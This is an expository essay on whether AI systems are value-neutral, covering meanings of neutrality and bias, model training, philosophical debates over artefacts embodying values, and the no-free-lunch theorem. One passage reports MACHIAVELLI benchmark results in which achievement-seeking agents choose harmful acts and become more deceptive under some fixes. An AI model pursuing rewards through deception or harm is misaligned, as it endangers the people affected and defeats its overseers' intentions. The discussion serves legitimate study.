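# Are AI systems value-neutral? Embedded values, ideology, and the argument from unbalanced data and training for accuracy

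## What does it mean to call an AI system neutral, biased or ideological?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that produces predictions, rankings, decisions or text, today mostly by applying patterns found in large amounts of data. People disagree about whether such a system is a neutral instrument or carries values and political leanings of its own. In 2018 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the US Congress that the company delivers search results "in a neutral way". Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, wrote in 2021 that AI is not neutral. Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, compares the two statements and finds the same disagreement more widely, with Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk among those who hold up neutrality as a goal and Pope Francis among those who denied that algorithms are neutral.

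Some groups of people supply more of the examples a program learns from than others do. A common argument on Crawford's side is that a program trained to be accurate overall will therefore work best for the groups that supply the most. Anyone testing this argument first needs to be clear about what "neutral" means. Pichai was talking about how Google ranks web pages and Crawford about AI as a whole, so they may not contradict each other.

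### Five claims behind one word

Sometimes calling a tool "neutral" means that the tool, whether a hammer or a program, is neither good nor bad in itself, and that only what people do with it deserves praise or blame. Philosophers call this the value-neutrality thesis. In *The dangerous myth of ‘neutral’ technology*, the science writer Ball (2026) rejects it and suspects that people still hold it partly because it suits researchers who would rather not consider the ethics of an attractive technical problem. *Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) discusses a similar-sounding view held by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, that tools have no values independent of human ones. But Li traces a tool's values to the people who build and deploy it, which is compatible with the tool being full of values and so does not defend neutrality.

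Calling a system neutral can also mean that its conclusions rest only on the data. This use comes from the philosophy of science, where people have long argued over whether science can be value-free. Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values, which are standards that should lead to truth, such as accuracy or consistency, from non-epistemic values, which are moral, social, political or financial considerations that are no guide to truth. Research is neutral in this sense only if non-epistemic values play no role in its core work, such as gathering evidence, though they may play a role in applying for grants. Phillips-Brown imagines a scientist who finds signs that a pandemic virus came from a laboratory and discards them because she fears a war, and another who ignores signs that smoking causes cancer because a tobacco company pays for the work. Neither is neutral, even though the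 first has a decent motive.

"Neutral" can also mean that nothing outside a system's stated purpose affects its results. Many photocopiers are not neutral in this sense, because their manufacturers have made them refuse to copy banknotes in order to protect the currency. Most people are glad of this, so a failure of neutrality need not be a fault, though it can be. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that its search engine unfairly favoured the company's own shopping service over competitors. One competitor, the British price-comparison site Foundem, had dropped from the top three Google results to the 70s after a change to the algorithm in June 2006, while still ranking near the top on Yahoo and Microsoft.

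A system can also be called neutral in the sense that its results favour nobody. This claim is about effects, regardless of what produced them, and it is incomplete until someone specifies between whom the results should be even. In an example from Phillips-Brown, a newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, and decides to draw lots. If every candidate has a one-in-six chance, a Republican gets the interview four times out of six. If the newspaper first draws a party, each party has an even chance, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight. Phillips-Brown points out that the newspaper cannot give all candidates an equal chance and both parties an equal chance at the same time.

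Finally, a system may be neutral in that it takes no side in politics. Most public complaints about chatbots concern this kind of neutrality. In a speech in Alabama on 1 December 2026, US Vice President JD Vance said that the creators of almost every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, are "extremely progressive in their politics" and "will embed their worldview" in every answer, as webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reported. Other critics who deny that algorithms are neutral have different complaints. The internet scholar Safiya Noble, for instance, showed that search engines had returned sexualised results for the query "Black girls" even to people not looking for such material.

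An AI system can stick to the evidence and still take a political side, because there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts, as Stray (2025) explains in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. For example, an answer about a proposed tax that lists six real drawbacks and no benefits is one-sided, even though every sentence in it is true. Stray adds that training a system to have no effect on what people believe wouldn't help, since the system would lie to stop them from changing their minds.

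A case from Phillips-Brown shows how a system can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. Imagine a search engine whose designers give no thought to parties or policies, but give a lot of weight to how well known a subject is because people often want the well-known pages. Pages about a small party that struggles for public attention rank low, so fewer people read them and the party becomes even harder to notice. The designers can truthfully say that they took no side, because no political value entered the ranking. The results still disadvantage the party, and it has some ground for complaint, because the designers could just as well have given fame less weight. A party whose pages were less relevant under any weighting would also rank low, but it would not have that complaint.

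### Bias and ideology

"Bias" has at least two meanings that are easy to run together. In statistics it is the systematic part of an error:

bias = average estimate over many repetitions − true value

A kitchen scale that consistently reads 20 grams too high has a bias of 20 grams. A scale whose errors of a few grams cancel out over many weighings has no bias, though any single reading may be wrong. Bias in this statistical sense is not necessarily unjust. In the moral sense, an output is biased if it departs systematically from a standard of fair treatment, for example by burdening one group of people without good reason.

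Statistical bias and moral bias can each occur without the other. A miscalibrated kitchen scale is statistically biased without being unfair to anyone. Now suppose an employer uses a program to predict the lowest salary each applicant would accept, and that women, on average, would accept less than men for the same job. The program's predictions may be right on average for both sexes, so they have no statistical bias. But if the employer offers each person the predicted amount, women will on average earn less for equal work, and the offers are biased by the standard of equal pay. So a charge of bias is clear only when it comes with a statistical or moral standard for checking the output.

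The research literature often leaves the standard unclear. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) gathered 6,520 AI papers about bias published after 2000 and used a program to group the abstracts by the words they shared. Three of the 18 resulting topics concerned social and ethical bias, and the others concerned algorithms, data and particular applications. These counts of topics do not show what share of the papers dealt with ethics. Some researchers treated bias as a statistical setting to adjust, without suggesting that it was undesirable. In one technical sense, a learning program even needs bias. Jarrahi and colleagues quote Dietterich and Kong, two computer scientists who pointed out in 1995 that a program with no preference among possible patterns would treat every future outcome as equally likely, and so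 could predict nothing.

An ideology is a connected set of beliefs and values about how society should be ordered, which makes it more than a bias in either sense. A face-recognition program that makes more mistakes with darker skin gives morally biased results, but it has no view about society. *Is AI racist?* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a disagreement between two Belgians that reflects this difference. Patrick Charlier, who directs the country's public anti-discrimination body, had said that AI can be racist. The computer scientist Hugues Bersini replied that racism involves taking a position or having negative feelings towards foreigners, and that AI has neither feelings nor intentions. Both can be right if Charlier was talking about the systems' outputs.

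Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make the matter harder because they produce sentences about how society should be ordered. Researchers can ask a model about taxes, abortion and immigration and check whether its answers tend towards one side. They can measure this political leaning without settling whether the program believes anything. A leaning on one question would be weak evidence of anything like an ideology. Answers that form a consistent outlook across many questions, as a committed partisan's do, would be stronger evidence, at least of an ideology expressed in the text. Vance's accusation is different because it concerns the developers' ideology, and whether their views influence the model's answers is an empirical question.

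### How people make a model

Most AI systems contain a model, a mathematical rule that turns an input into an output. For example, a bank might want help deciding whom to lend to.

Someone at the bank first has to choose a task, which means turning the goal of good lending decisions into something a computer can predict. This might be whether an applicant will miss three payments within two years, how much profit the loan will make, or whether repaying it will cause the borrower hardship. The choice of task can change the decision about the same applicant.

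Next, the bank collects records of past loans, each with facts such as income, debts and length of employment. Staff decide how many years to go back and which facts to include. The records are incomplete because the bank knows how a loan turned out only for people it lent to.

Each record also needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Here the labels are "repaid" and "defaulted", and the bank must decide whether a borrower who paid everything four months late counts as a defaulter. In other projects, people attach the labels by hand. For example, a company building a filter for abusive comments may pay workers to read thousands of comments and mark the abusive ones, following instructions about what counts as abuse.

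The engineers then pick a loss function, the numerical penalty for errors that training is meant to reduce. A simple one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. Another common choice, for models that give probabilities, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome. If the model gave repayment a probability of 0.9 and the borrower repaid, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the borrower defaulted, it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, so the penalty for a confident mistake is some twenty times the penalty for a confident success. The engineers could also set a larger penalty for missing a future defaulter than for turning away a reliable borrower, or the reverse.

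Training is the search for a model with a low penalty. The model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the computer changes them little by little in whichever direction lowers the average loss on the training examples. With *n* examples, where *x* stands for the facts about a borrower, *y* for the label and *f* for the model, that average is

(1/*n*) × [loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + loss(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + loss(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

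"Training for accuracy" here means choosing the model with the smallest average loss, which is technically called empirical risk minimisation. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the share of wrong answers, so a loss of 0.05 is an accuracy of 95 per cent. Every example counts equally in the average unless the engineers decide otherwise. They also choose the type of model, its size and when to stop training.

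A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers test it on examples they have held back. To compare models from different makers, researchers use benchmarks, which *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes as datasets combined with measures of performance on some task. People choose which tasks belong in a benchmark and, if there are several, how much each contributes to the overall ranking. They also choose how to judge the benchmark itself. Its scores might agree with other accepted tests, predict results that people care about, or carry over to conditions outside the laboratory, and a benchmark can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Making Intelligence* compares benchmarking with intelligence testing. Binet and Simon wrote the first IQ test in 1905 to pick out pupils with learning difficulties, and that purpose helped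 to determine what the test measured. Researchers also tend to build the kinds of model that score well on popular benchmarks.

The last stage is deployment, when people put the model to use. If the model predicts a 12 per cent risk of default, the bank still has to decide what level of risk is too high for a loan, whether an employee reviews refusals and whether applicants can appeal. Its decisions also determine which borrowers will appear in the next round of data.

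### What is different about a language model

A language model goes through the same stages, but developers train it in two main steps. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nobody has to label the text, because the token that actually comes next is the right answer. The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22; at 0.01 it is about 4.61. Developers still decide which sources to collect, which languages to include, what to filter out as spam or abuse, and how often to repeat material they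 consider good.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a question, it may well add more questions, as a list on a web page would. Post-training trains it to answer. People write examples of good replies, and the model trains on those. Raters also choose the better of two replies. Developers often train a second model to predict these ratings, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Many companies also write rules for the model, such as when to refuse a request or how to handle a political dispute, and use other models to grade replies against them. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can use the result of that check as the score.

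The target of training therefore changes between stages. In pretraining, a good output is one that matches what somebody wrote. In much of post-training, it is one that raters prefer or that best fits the rules, so developers have to decide who the raters are, what instructions they get and what the rules say.

The company that runs a chatbot also makes choices that affect its answers. It usually places its own instructions ahead of each conversation, and it may connect the model to a search engine, whose ranking affects what information the model receives. Two products can contain the same pretrained model and answer the same political question differently, so a measurement of political leaning applies to the particular version and instructions tested.

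## Can a technology carry values at all?

The value-neutrality thesis covers every technology, and philosophers debated it using examples such as guns and bridges long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Its most explicit defence is Joseph Pitt's *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). Pitt claims that artefacts, meaning physical things people make to do a job, *cannot* embody values. Heyndels (2023) points out in *Technology and Neutrality* that this is a stronger claim than saying most artefacts happen not to embody them. One clear counterexample, even an imaginary one, would therefore refute Pitt's claim.

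### Where would a value sit?

Pitt defines a value as a person's or group's endorsement of some preferred state of affairs. This endorsement motivates them to act. Someone who values road safety, for example, prefers a world with fewer accidents and drives more slowly to help bring it about. A crash barrier has no preferences or motives, so by this definition it cannot hold values.

Suppose a racist official orders a road bridge so low that buses cannot pass under it, and somebody claims that the bridge itself is racist. Pitt asks where in the bridge the racism is. The blueprint gives numbers for both the bridge's height and the depth of the roadbed, and nothing about the height marks it as a value. The finished bridge has a weight and a colour, but its supposed racism has neither. People also see different things in the same artefact. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige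 to the university's president and a route to a professional career to a player, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. If artefacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values from the artefacts.
2. Nobody can identify values from artefacts.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

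In the trivial sense, technologies carry values because people make decisions in designing them, and all decisions involve values. In Miller's example, engineers are considering a cheaper way to cast concrete ceilings. They have to decide how sure they must be that it is safe, which depends on how much they care about safety compared with cost. The ceiling they build reflects that choice. Pitt accepts this but thinks it means only that human decisions involve values, which everybody already knew.

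He also has a moral worry that if people start finding values in machines, they will blame the machines for their own choices.

### The politics of a low bridge

The bridge in Pitt's challenge comes from Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had about two hundred low overpasses built over Long Island's parkways. Some cleared the kerb by only nine feet, too low for the twelve-foot buses. According to Winner, Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, away from places such as Jones Beach park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

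Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people. He argues that anything that settles such an arrangement is political, and that a design can settle one before anybody decides to use the artefact well or badly. Some artefacts are therefore political because of their design, and people who judge only the uses will miss this. Drivers on the parkway may have only wanted to get to the beach, but the bridges still determined who could make the trip.

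Some of Winner's other examples are easier for Pitt to answer. In the 1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his Chicago factory. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and he gave them up after three years. But unskilled workers could run them, and by then he had used them to destroy the skilled moulders' union. In a factory without a union, the same machines would have made the same poor castings without this effect, so Pitt can say the politics lay in how McCormick used them. It is harder for him to say this about a nine-foot bridge, because it stops a twelve-foot bus regardless of what anyone now wants.

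Winner also thinks that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, particular political arrangements. He cites the environmentalist Denis Hayes, who warned that a society relying mainly on nuclear power might be safe only under a totalitarian government. So far the evidence is against this prediction, since France has generated most of its electricity from nuclear power for decades and is still a democracy.

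The story about Moses may not be true. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls it "counterfactual" and traces it to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which supports the claim about the bridges with two interviews. Sidney Shapiro was an engineer who had worked for Moses, and Moses had supposedly told him to build too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, described almost half a century after the event how he had noticed a low bridge and measured it with his arm. His measurement is evidence of the height, but he inferred the motive. Later writers added details of their own. A German retelling that Joerges quotes makes Moses an architect and his parkways the only way to reach the beaches.

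If Joerges is right, these bridges are not a proven case of racist design. But the argument against Pitt doesn't depend on them. Pitt says that artefacts *cannot* embody values, and an imaginary official who did what Moses supposedly did would test that claim just as well. The dispute also helps Pitt's opponents a little, because historians are arguing over witnesses and documents to find out what a design was for, which would make no sense if there were no fact to find.

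### Values that designers put there on purpose

Winner's examples leave open when exactly an artefact embodies a value. In 2014, the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argued that an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and if, because of that design, using it properly tends to promote the value. Sea dikes, for example, embody safety because engineers design them to protect people from floods, and dikes that work do protect them.

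Both conditions are needed. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because its makers designed it to cut bread. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even if its makers cared about patients, because it does not help them. On this account, a technology can also embody a value without achieving it every time. A sound dike still embodies safety even if an exceptional storm floods the village behind it.

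Pitt could reply that "designed for safety" describes the engineers rather than the dike. If a landslide left an identical bank of earth in the same place, it would protect the village equally well, and nobody would say that it embodied a value. The bank and the dike differ only in their history. This is true, but many ordinary facts about objects depend on their history. A perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit because of who printed it, and "counterfeit" still accurately describes the note. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore don't need the value to be a physical part of the dike.

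The philosopher Michael Klenk raises a different objection, that an account tied to the original designers cannot explain how an artefact's values change. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but armies later used it for that. Heyndels therefore also counts the purposes of later users. If an artefact's main use comes to differ morally from its original purpose, the artefact can come to embody a different value. This moves Heyndels somewhat closer to Pitt, who always said that use was what mattered. But a use changes what a thing is for only if it is settled and helps to explain why people keep making the thing, so one person's misuse does not count.

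### Can anyone check?

Pitt's demand for evidence still needs an answer. Miller first replaces his definition of a value with a broader one, on which a value is anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. A person can value the beauty of mathematics in this sense without any motive to do mathematics. Miller then offers a test. An artefact embodies a value if three things are true:

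- it has a function that reflects the value;
- it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively;
- there is no other reasonable justification for those features.

A city bench with high bars between the seats passes the test if the bars have no purpose except to stop people from lying down. The bench then embodies the aim of keeping homeless people from sleeping there. If the bars also help elderly people to stand up, they have another reasonable justification, and the test no longer gives that result. Whether the bench embodies that aim therefore depends on facts that people can investigate, but the investigation requires some judgement because people may disagree about which justifications are reasonable. Miller replies that scientific observation also requires judgement. Without a theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would have been a report of water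 drops behaving oddly near charged plates.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that artefacts last. A low bridge stays low even after people change their minds about segregation and repeal the laws that supported it. Engineers could have made the New York subway accessible to disabled people when they first planned it, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up again. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a Commodore Amiga from the 1980s still controlled the air conditioning of nineteen schools in 2015, because a replacement would have cost between $1.5 million and $2 million. If a choice can outlive everyone who made it, calling the value "embedded" means more than that somebody once made a decision. The argument is weaker for some AI systems, such as a chatbot whose instructions a company can rewrite in an afternoon. But a government that has built its records and procedures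 around a program for awarding benefits may be stuck with it for decades.

Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but not with all of his reasons. Miller had argued that values need not be identifiable at all, since many of them work precisely because nobody notices them. Heyndels replies that something can go unnoticed and still be identifiable. A person who cannot program will not see in the code of a social network whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might. He thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat artefacts as mere matter. A physicist can give the mass and shape of a hammer, but to say that it is a good hammer or a broken one, somebody has to know what hammers are for. Heyndels's own argument is:

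1. Artefacts have functions as well as physical properties.
2. Researchers can identify functions empirically.
3. If they can identify functions, they can identify moral values from artefacts.
4. So Pitt is wrong that nobody can identify values from artefacts.

Work in several fields provides good evidence that researchers can identify functions. Biologists discovered that the heart pumps blood. Historians work out what an object's makers wanted it to do, and anthropologists can discover that a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity even if no member of the tribe intended this or knows about it.

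The step from functions to values is less secure. Suppose researchers show that the spikes on a bench keep homeless people away and that the council wanted them to. A resident who approves of the spikes can accept both findings. The research identifies the council's aim and the people the design burdens, but whether the aim was wrong remains a moral question. The findings are still enough to answer Pitt, who denied that anyone could find such an aim in an artefact.

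### AI as a system of people, rules and programs

An AI system rarely works alone, as the lending bank in the previous section showed. Van de Poel later extended his account to AI by treating an AI system as a combination of five kinds of parts. At the bank, the technical artefacts include the computers and the application form. The people include loan officers and borrowers. The institutions are the rules that people follow, such as one that lets borrowers appeal a refusal. An artificial agent might be a program that approves small loans by itself and adjusts as new repayments come in. Technical norms are rules in code that constrain the agent, such as one that makes it pass doubtful cases to an employee.

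People have values of their own and can put values into the other parts, but Van de Poel does not say that they *embody* values, because nobody designed them. Usually, nobody designs a whole lending system at once either. He therefore proposes that a system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of the parts designed for it, provided that people follow the institutions and programs follow the technical norms. The bank's system could embody fairness because of a good appeals procedure, even if its computers and forms have nothing to do with fairness.

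Unlike a bridge, an artificial agent that keeps learning may drift away from the behaviour its designers wanted. A value they built in can then be lost without anyone deciding to remove it. Van de Poel concludes that people have to keep monitoring and redesigning such systems.

This is a weaker answer to Pitt than it looks, because he was talking about artefacts and could accept almost everything Van de Poel says about systems. If a technology includes people and their rules, it is unsurprising that it also includes values, and Heyndels notes that the neutrality thesis is much harder to defend on such a broad definition.

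The broad view is more useful for finding out where an effect comes from. For example, a program might sell each advertising space on a website to the highest bidder. If shops pay a lot to reach young women, an engineering firm with a modest budget would end up showing its job advertisement mostly to men. Someone reading the code would find an auction and no mention of sex. The uneven result comes from the auction combined with the shops' high bids, and the people who run the website could change it by selling job advertisements another way.

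### Programs that rank their options morally

AI may offer a more direct way to refute Pitt, because some programs seem to do what he said artefacts cannot. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, start from Pitt's view that people use values to rank states of affairs and choose between them. Unlike a bridge, an artificial agent has a goal, ranks the available actions and picks one. If developers give it a model of morality, and it reliably ranks and chooses actions accordingly, it embodies moral values. They conclude that the neutrality thesis is false because such agents exist.

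The model of morality matters to this argument. A cash machine that correctly displays a customer's balance behaves honestly, but Swoboda and Lauwaert deny that it embodies honesty, since it has no representation of honesty.

Their evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a set of tests that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 text-based adventure games in which the player repeatedly chooses what to do next. In one game, a hunter points a rifle at the player, who can shoot him, grab the rifle or kick his legs away. Eliminating the hunter earns an achievement, so an agent that has learned by trial and error to collect achievements has an incentive to shoot. Pan and colleagues labelled the scenes and actions using 13 categories of wrongdoing, including killing, stealing and deception.

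They tried two ways of making agents behave better. The first was an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgements that scores each possible action for immorality and makes the agent less likely to choose actions with high scores. With this addition, an agent that had learned by trial and error did better in ten categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. The second was to instruct GPT-4, a language model, to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others. It then did slightly worse on deception and better on everything else. It did best overall when it was also instructed not to care about achievements.

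The tests show that developers can shift an agent's behaviour in a moral direction. They are weaker evidence that the agents *reliably* uphold a value such as honesty, since both methods made deception slightly or clearly worse. The artificial conscience comes closer than any bridge to meeting Pitt's challenge to point to the value, because an engineer can point to the immorality score, change it and watch the agent choose differently.

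But Pitt defined a value as an *endorsement*, and it is doubtful that the agent endorses anything. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that it has beliefs, desires or consciousness. They think an agent has values if it ranks options and acts on the ranking. By that standard, the agent without a conscience, which they call the "value-free version", also has values, though different and worse ones, because it ranks shooting the hunter above sparing him. If ranking is not enough, Pitt can say that the conscience records the developers' values in numbers, much as a blueprint records the official's wishes in feet.

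The instructions to GPT-4 are an even less convincing counterexample. The same model behaves differently under different instructions, which looks a lot like one tool with several uses.

Swoboda and Lauwaert also use a simpler criterion, on which a technology is not neutral if its design gives people good reason to expect results in line with a value. This criterion does refute the neutrality thesis, but it applies equally well to sea dikes, and even to the cash machine that they wanted to exclude, so the refutation no longer depends on moral representation. AI agents add a new kind of example rather than a new refutation. Their designers can build in a ranking that then applies to situations the designers never foresaw.

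Swoboda and Lauwaert also suggest that, if Pitt were right, aligning AI with moral values would be conceptually impossible. This does not follow, because Pitt can agree that developers should make their systems behave well, including by publishing rules for them, and still insist that the values belong to the developers.

### What is left of Pitt's challenge, and effects that nobody intended

Pitt is right that a value is not part of a machine the way a bolt is, and he is right to ask for evidence. The charge "This system embeds racism" is empty until the person making it can name the feature responsible, describe its effects and say what would show the charge to be mistaken. His critics agree that people remain responsible for what they make and do, but they add that people can use claims of neutrality as an excuse. Miller recalls that Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister,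 presented himself at Nuremberg as a technical man who had not concerned himself with politics.

Pitt cannot maintain that only uses are open to judgement, because a bench that nobody can lie down on is a good or bad idea even before anyone tries to sleep on it.

Somebody chose the purpose of the benches and dikes, but many complaints about AI concern effects that no one wanted. Pitt's critics disagree about whether a technology can embody values its designers didn't intend. Van de Poel requires intention. If a recommendation system meant to serve its customers traps them in narrow circles of opinion, he would say that it fails to embody respect and truth, not that it embodies their opposites. Without this requirement, he fears, every bread knife would embody murder. Klenk and others reply that the design only has to make the effect likely.

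Heyndels also accepts unintended effects that contribute to harmful social inequality. One example is an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. But he admits that nearly any object contributes to nearly any system in some small way, as a water bottle contributes to the global economy by keeping a worker from getting thirsty. A reasonable rule for separating the camera from the bottle and the knife is to count an effect only if it occurs regularly in normal use and results from a feature that the designers could have made differently. The camera meets this rule, but the bread knife doesn't because murder is not a normal use of it.

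By this rule, Winner is right about the buses and buildings that kept disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect. His mechanical tomato harvester is a harder case. It cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Nobody planned this, and Winner blames decades of agricultural research that had favoured big business. But a machine's price depends on more than its design, and the fall in the number of growers does not show whether the engineers could have built a cheap harvester.

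A design that regularly harms one group does not necessarily reflect its makers' opinion of that group. Miller is too quick to suggest that the HP camera, and early colour film that reproduced dark skin badly, may reveal "tacit racist value judgments" on the part of their makers. They may, but the makers may also have tested their products on too few people and never noticed the problem. Once customers have complained, though, the makers can no longer say they didn't know, and if they go on selling the same camera, they are choosing to accept its failures.

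## Would a learning algorithm be value-free if its data were perfect?

If HP's engineers tested their camera on too few dark-skinned people, more varied test data might have prevented its failures. Many people conclude from cases like this that prejudice gets into AI through the data, and that the mathematics that processes the data is neutral. In a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, 40 per cent of respondents thought that computer programs could make decisions without human bias.

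The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, asks whether a learning algorithm could be value-free even in principle. She sets aside flawed data and fallible engineers, and imagines a superhuman engineer with no interest in money or status. Perfect data for this engineer would be accurate, cover everyone they should and carry no trace of past injustice, but they would still be finite and include nothing from the future. Johnson argues that a program making real decisions about people would still contain values, because it would need assumptions that the data do not supply and because it would sometimes be wrong.

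### Why data are not enough

Suppose a bank has flawless records in which every borrower earning over £30,000 repaid and every borrower earning under £20,000 defaulted. Nobody in the records earned between those amounts. Someone earning £25,000 now applies. A rule that lends to everyone earning above £21,000 fits the records perfectly, and so does a rule with a cutoff of £29,000, but only the first would approve this applicant. More records could fill this gap, but other gaps would remain, because new applicants differ from old ones in many ways at once.

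A finite body of data fits many different general conclusions, which philosophers call underdetermination. David Hume raised a related problem in the eighteenth century. The past is a guide to the future only if the future will resemble it, and the only evidence for this assumption is that it has worked so far. Someone who accepts the assumption still has to decide which resemblances matter.

Every learner therefore needs some assumptions that go beyond the data, such as a preference for simple rules. Johnson calls these canons of inference, and computer scientists call them inductive bias, where "bias" doesn't imply unfairness. The best-known list of respectable canons comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These are all epistemic values, and according to the value-free ideal, only such values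 may decide what scientists conclude. Johnson's real target is this ideal, which is much easier to defend than the idea that an algorithm is "just maths".

### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Underdetermination also has a mathematical form, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate with an example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. Each bowl is either tasty or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method specifies a guess for the first day and for each possible run of earlier bowls. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, and so 2⁷ = 128 possible methods.

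Each of these methods makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. So its average error is one half, the same as for tossing a coin. A method that expects a third good bowl after two good ones does no better on average than a method that expects a bad one.

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that if every possible way of assigning the right answers is equally likely, all learning algorithms are equally accurate, on average, on cases they have not seen. When a program has to sort things into two classes, that average is 50 per cent.

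This conclusion depends on the assumption that every assignment of answers is equally likely. If that were true, past data would carry no information about the future, so no method of learning from the past would work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that Wolpert has to justify this assumption and has not done so. They defend a weaker claim that does not need it, which is that for any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. Each such method has an inductive bias that suits some situations better than others.

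Real-world data seem to suit some biases very well. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that could produce them. A million alternating zeros and ones need only a very short program, but a million coin tosses almost certainly need one about as long as the list of results. Nearly all the datasets in Wolpert's average resemble the coin tosses, whereas real datasets have much more structure. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, including some on airline delays and on clicks, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned useful patterns. Language models also assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, even before training.

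These results explain why one kind of program can succeed at many different tasks, which the theorem might seem to rule out if read carelessly. But a preference for simple patterns is still a bias, and the fact that it helps predict airline delays doesn't show whether simple patterns are fair to people.

Some philosophers have used the theorem to argue for a role for moral values. Ravit Dotan argued in 2021 that accuracy alone cannot decide between hypotheses without assumptions about the problem. She held that other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, cannot decide either, because justifying them requires appealing to accuracy again, and concluded that non-epistemic values are natural candidates for making the choice. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, finds this inference hasty. The bank's engineers can base their assumptions on what they know about loans, for instance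 that someone's ability to repay rarely jumps at a precise income. They build this in because they think it is true and will make the predictions more accurate, so their reason is epistemic. The theorem shows that learners need assumptions, but not that any of those assumptions are moral.

### Can the assumptions be purely epistemic?

Johnson needs a further argument to show that the assumptions introduce moral and political values. She takes two from Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science who disputes that epistemic and non-epistemic values can be cleanly separated.

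Kuhn's list of canons includes consistency with accepted theories. Longino's alternative list includes novelty, because accepted theories have often ignored women or treated them as inferior, and requiring new theories to agree with accepted ones may repeat the mistake. This is a political reason to prefer novelty, but preferring consistency helps preserve the accepted theories, including whatever is unjust in them. Johnson concludes that choosing either list is value-laden. Defending Kuhn's list on purely epistemic grounds would assume what the defender has to prove.

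Johnson's other argument, which she calls constitutive, is that an epistemic value can take on the politics of the place where people apply it. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research on sleeping pills and driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have taken, and many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson says the trial researchers were following the value of simplicity, which favours theories with fewer kinds of things in them, and that in a society that treated men as the standard human beings, the simple theory was one about men.

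A program's designers face similar choices. They might prefer a model with a small, fixed number of parameters because it is simple, or a more flexible one because it can represent more differences between people. Johnson expects that if somebody keeps asking them why, they will eventually have to mention what the program is for and whom it will affect.

The Ambien case is weaker than it first appears. The standard dose was a factual mistake, and accuracy, the first item on Kuhn's list, was reason enough to test whether women needed a different dose. Perfect data on both sexes would have made the mistake easy to find. Johnson can reply that the direction of the mistake still needs explaining, since researchers who simplify have to treat somebody as typical, and they didn't pick men by accident. This is plausible as history, but it shows only that an epistemic value can conceal political assumptions,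 not that it always does.

### Good reasons that have nothing to do with politics

In his reply to Johnson, revised in December 2025, Sterkenburg objects to the suggestion that epistemic reasons are really moral or political ones, though he does not claim that machine learning is value-free. Machine learning textbooks contain many reasons for preferring one algorithm to another, and a good account of values should accommodate them.

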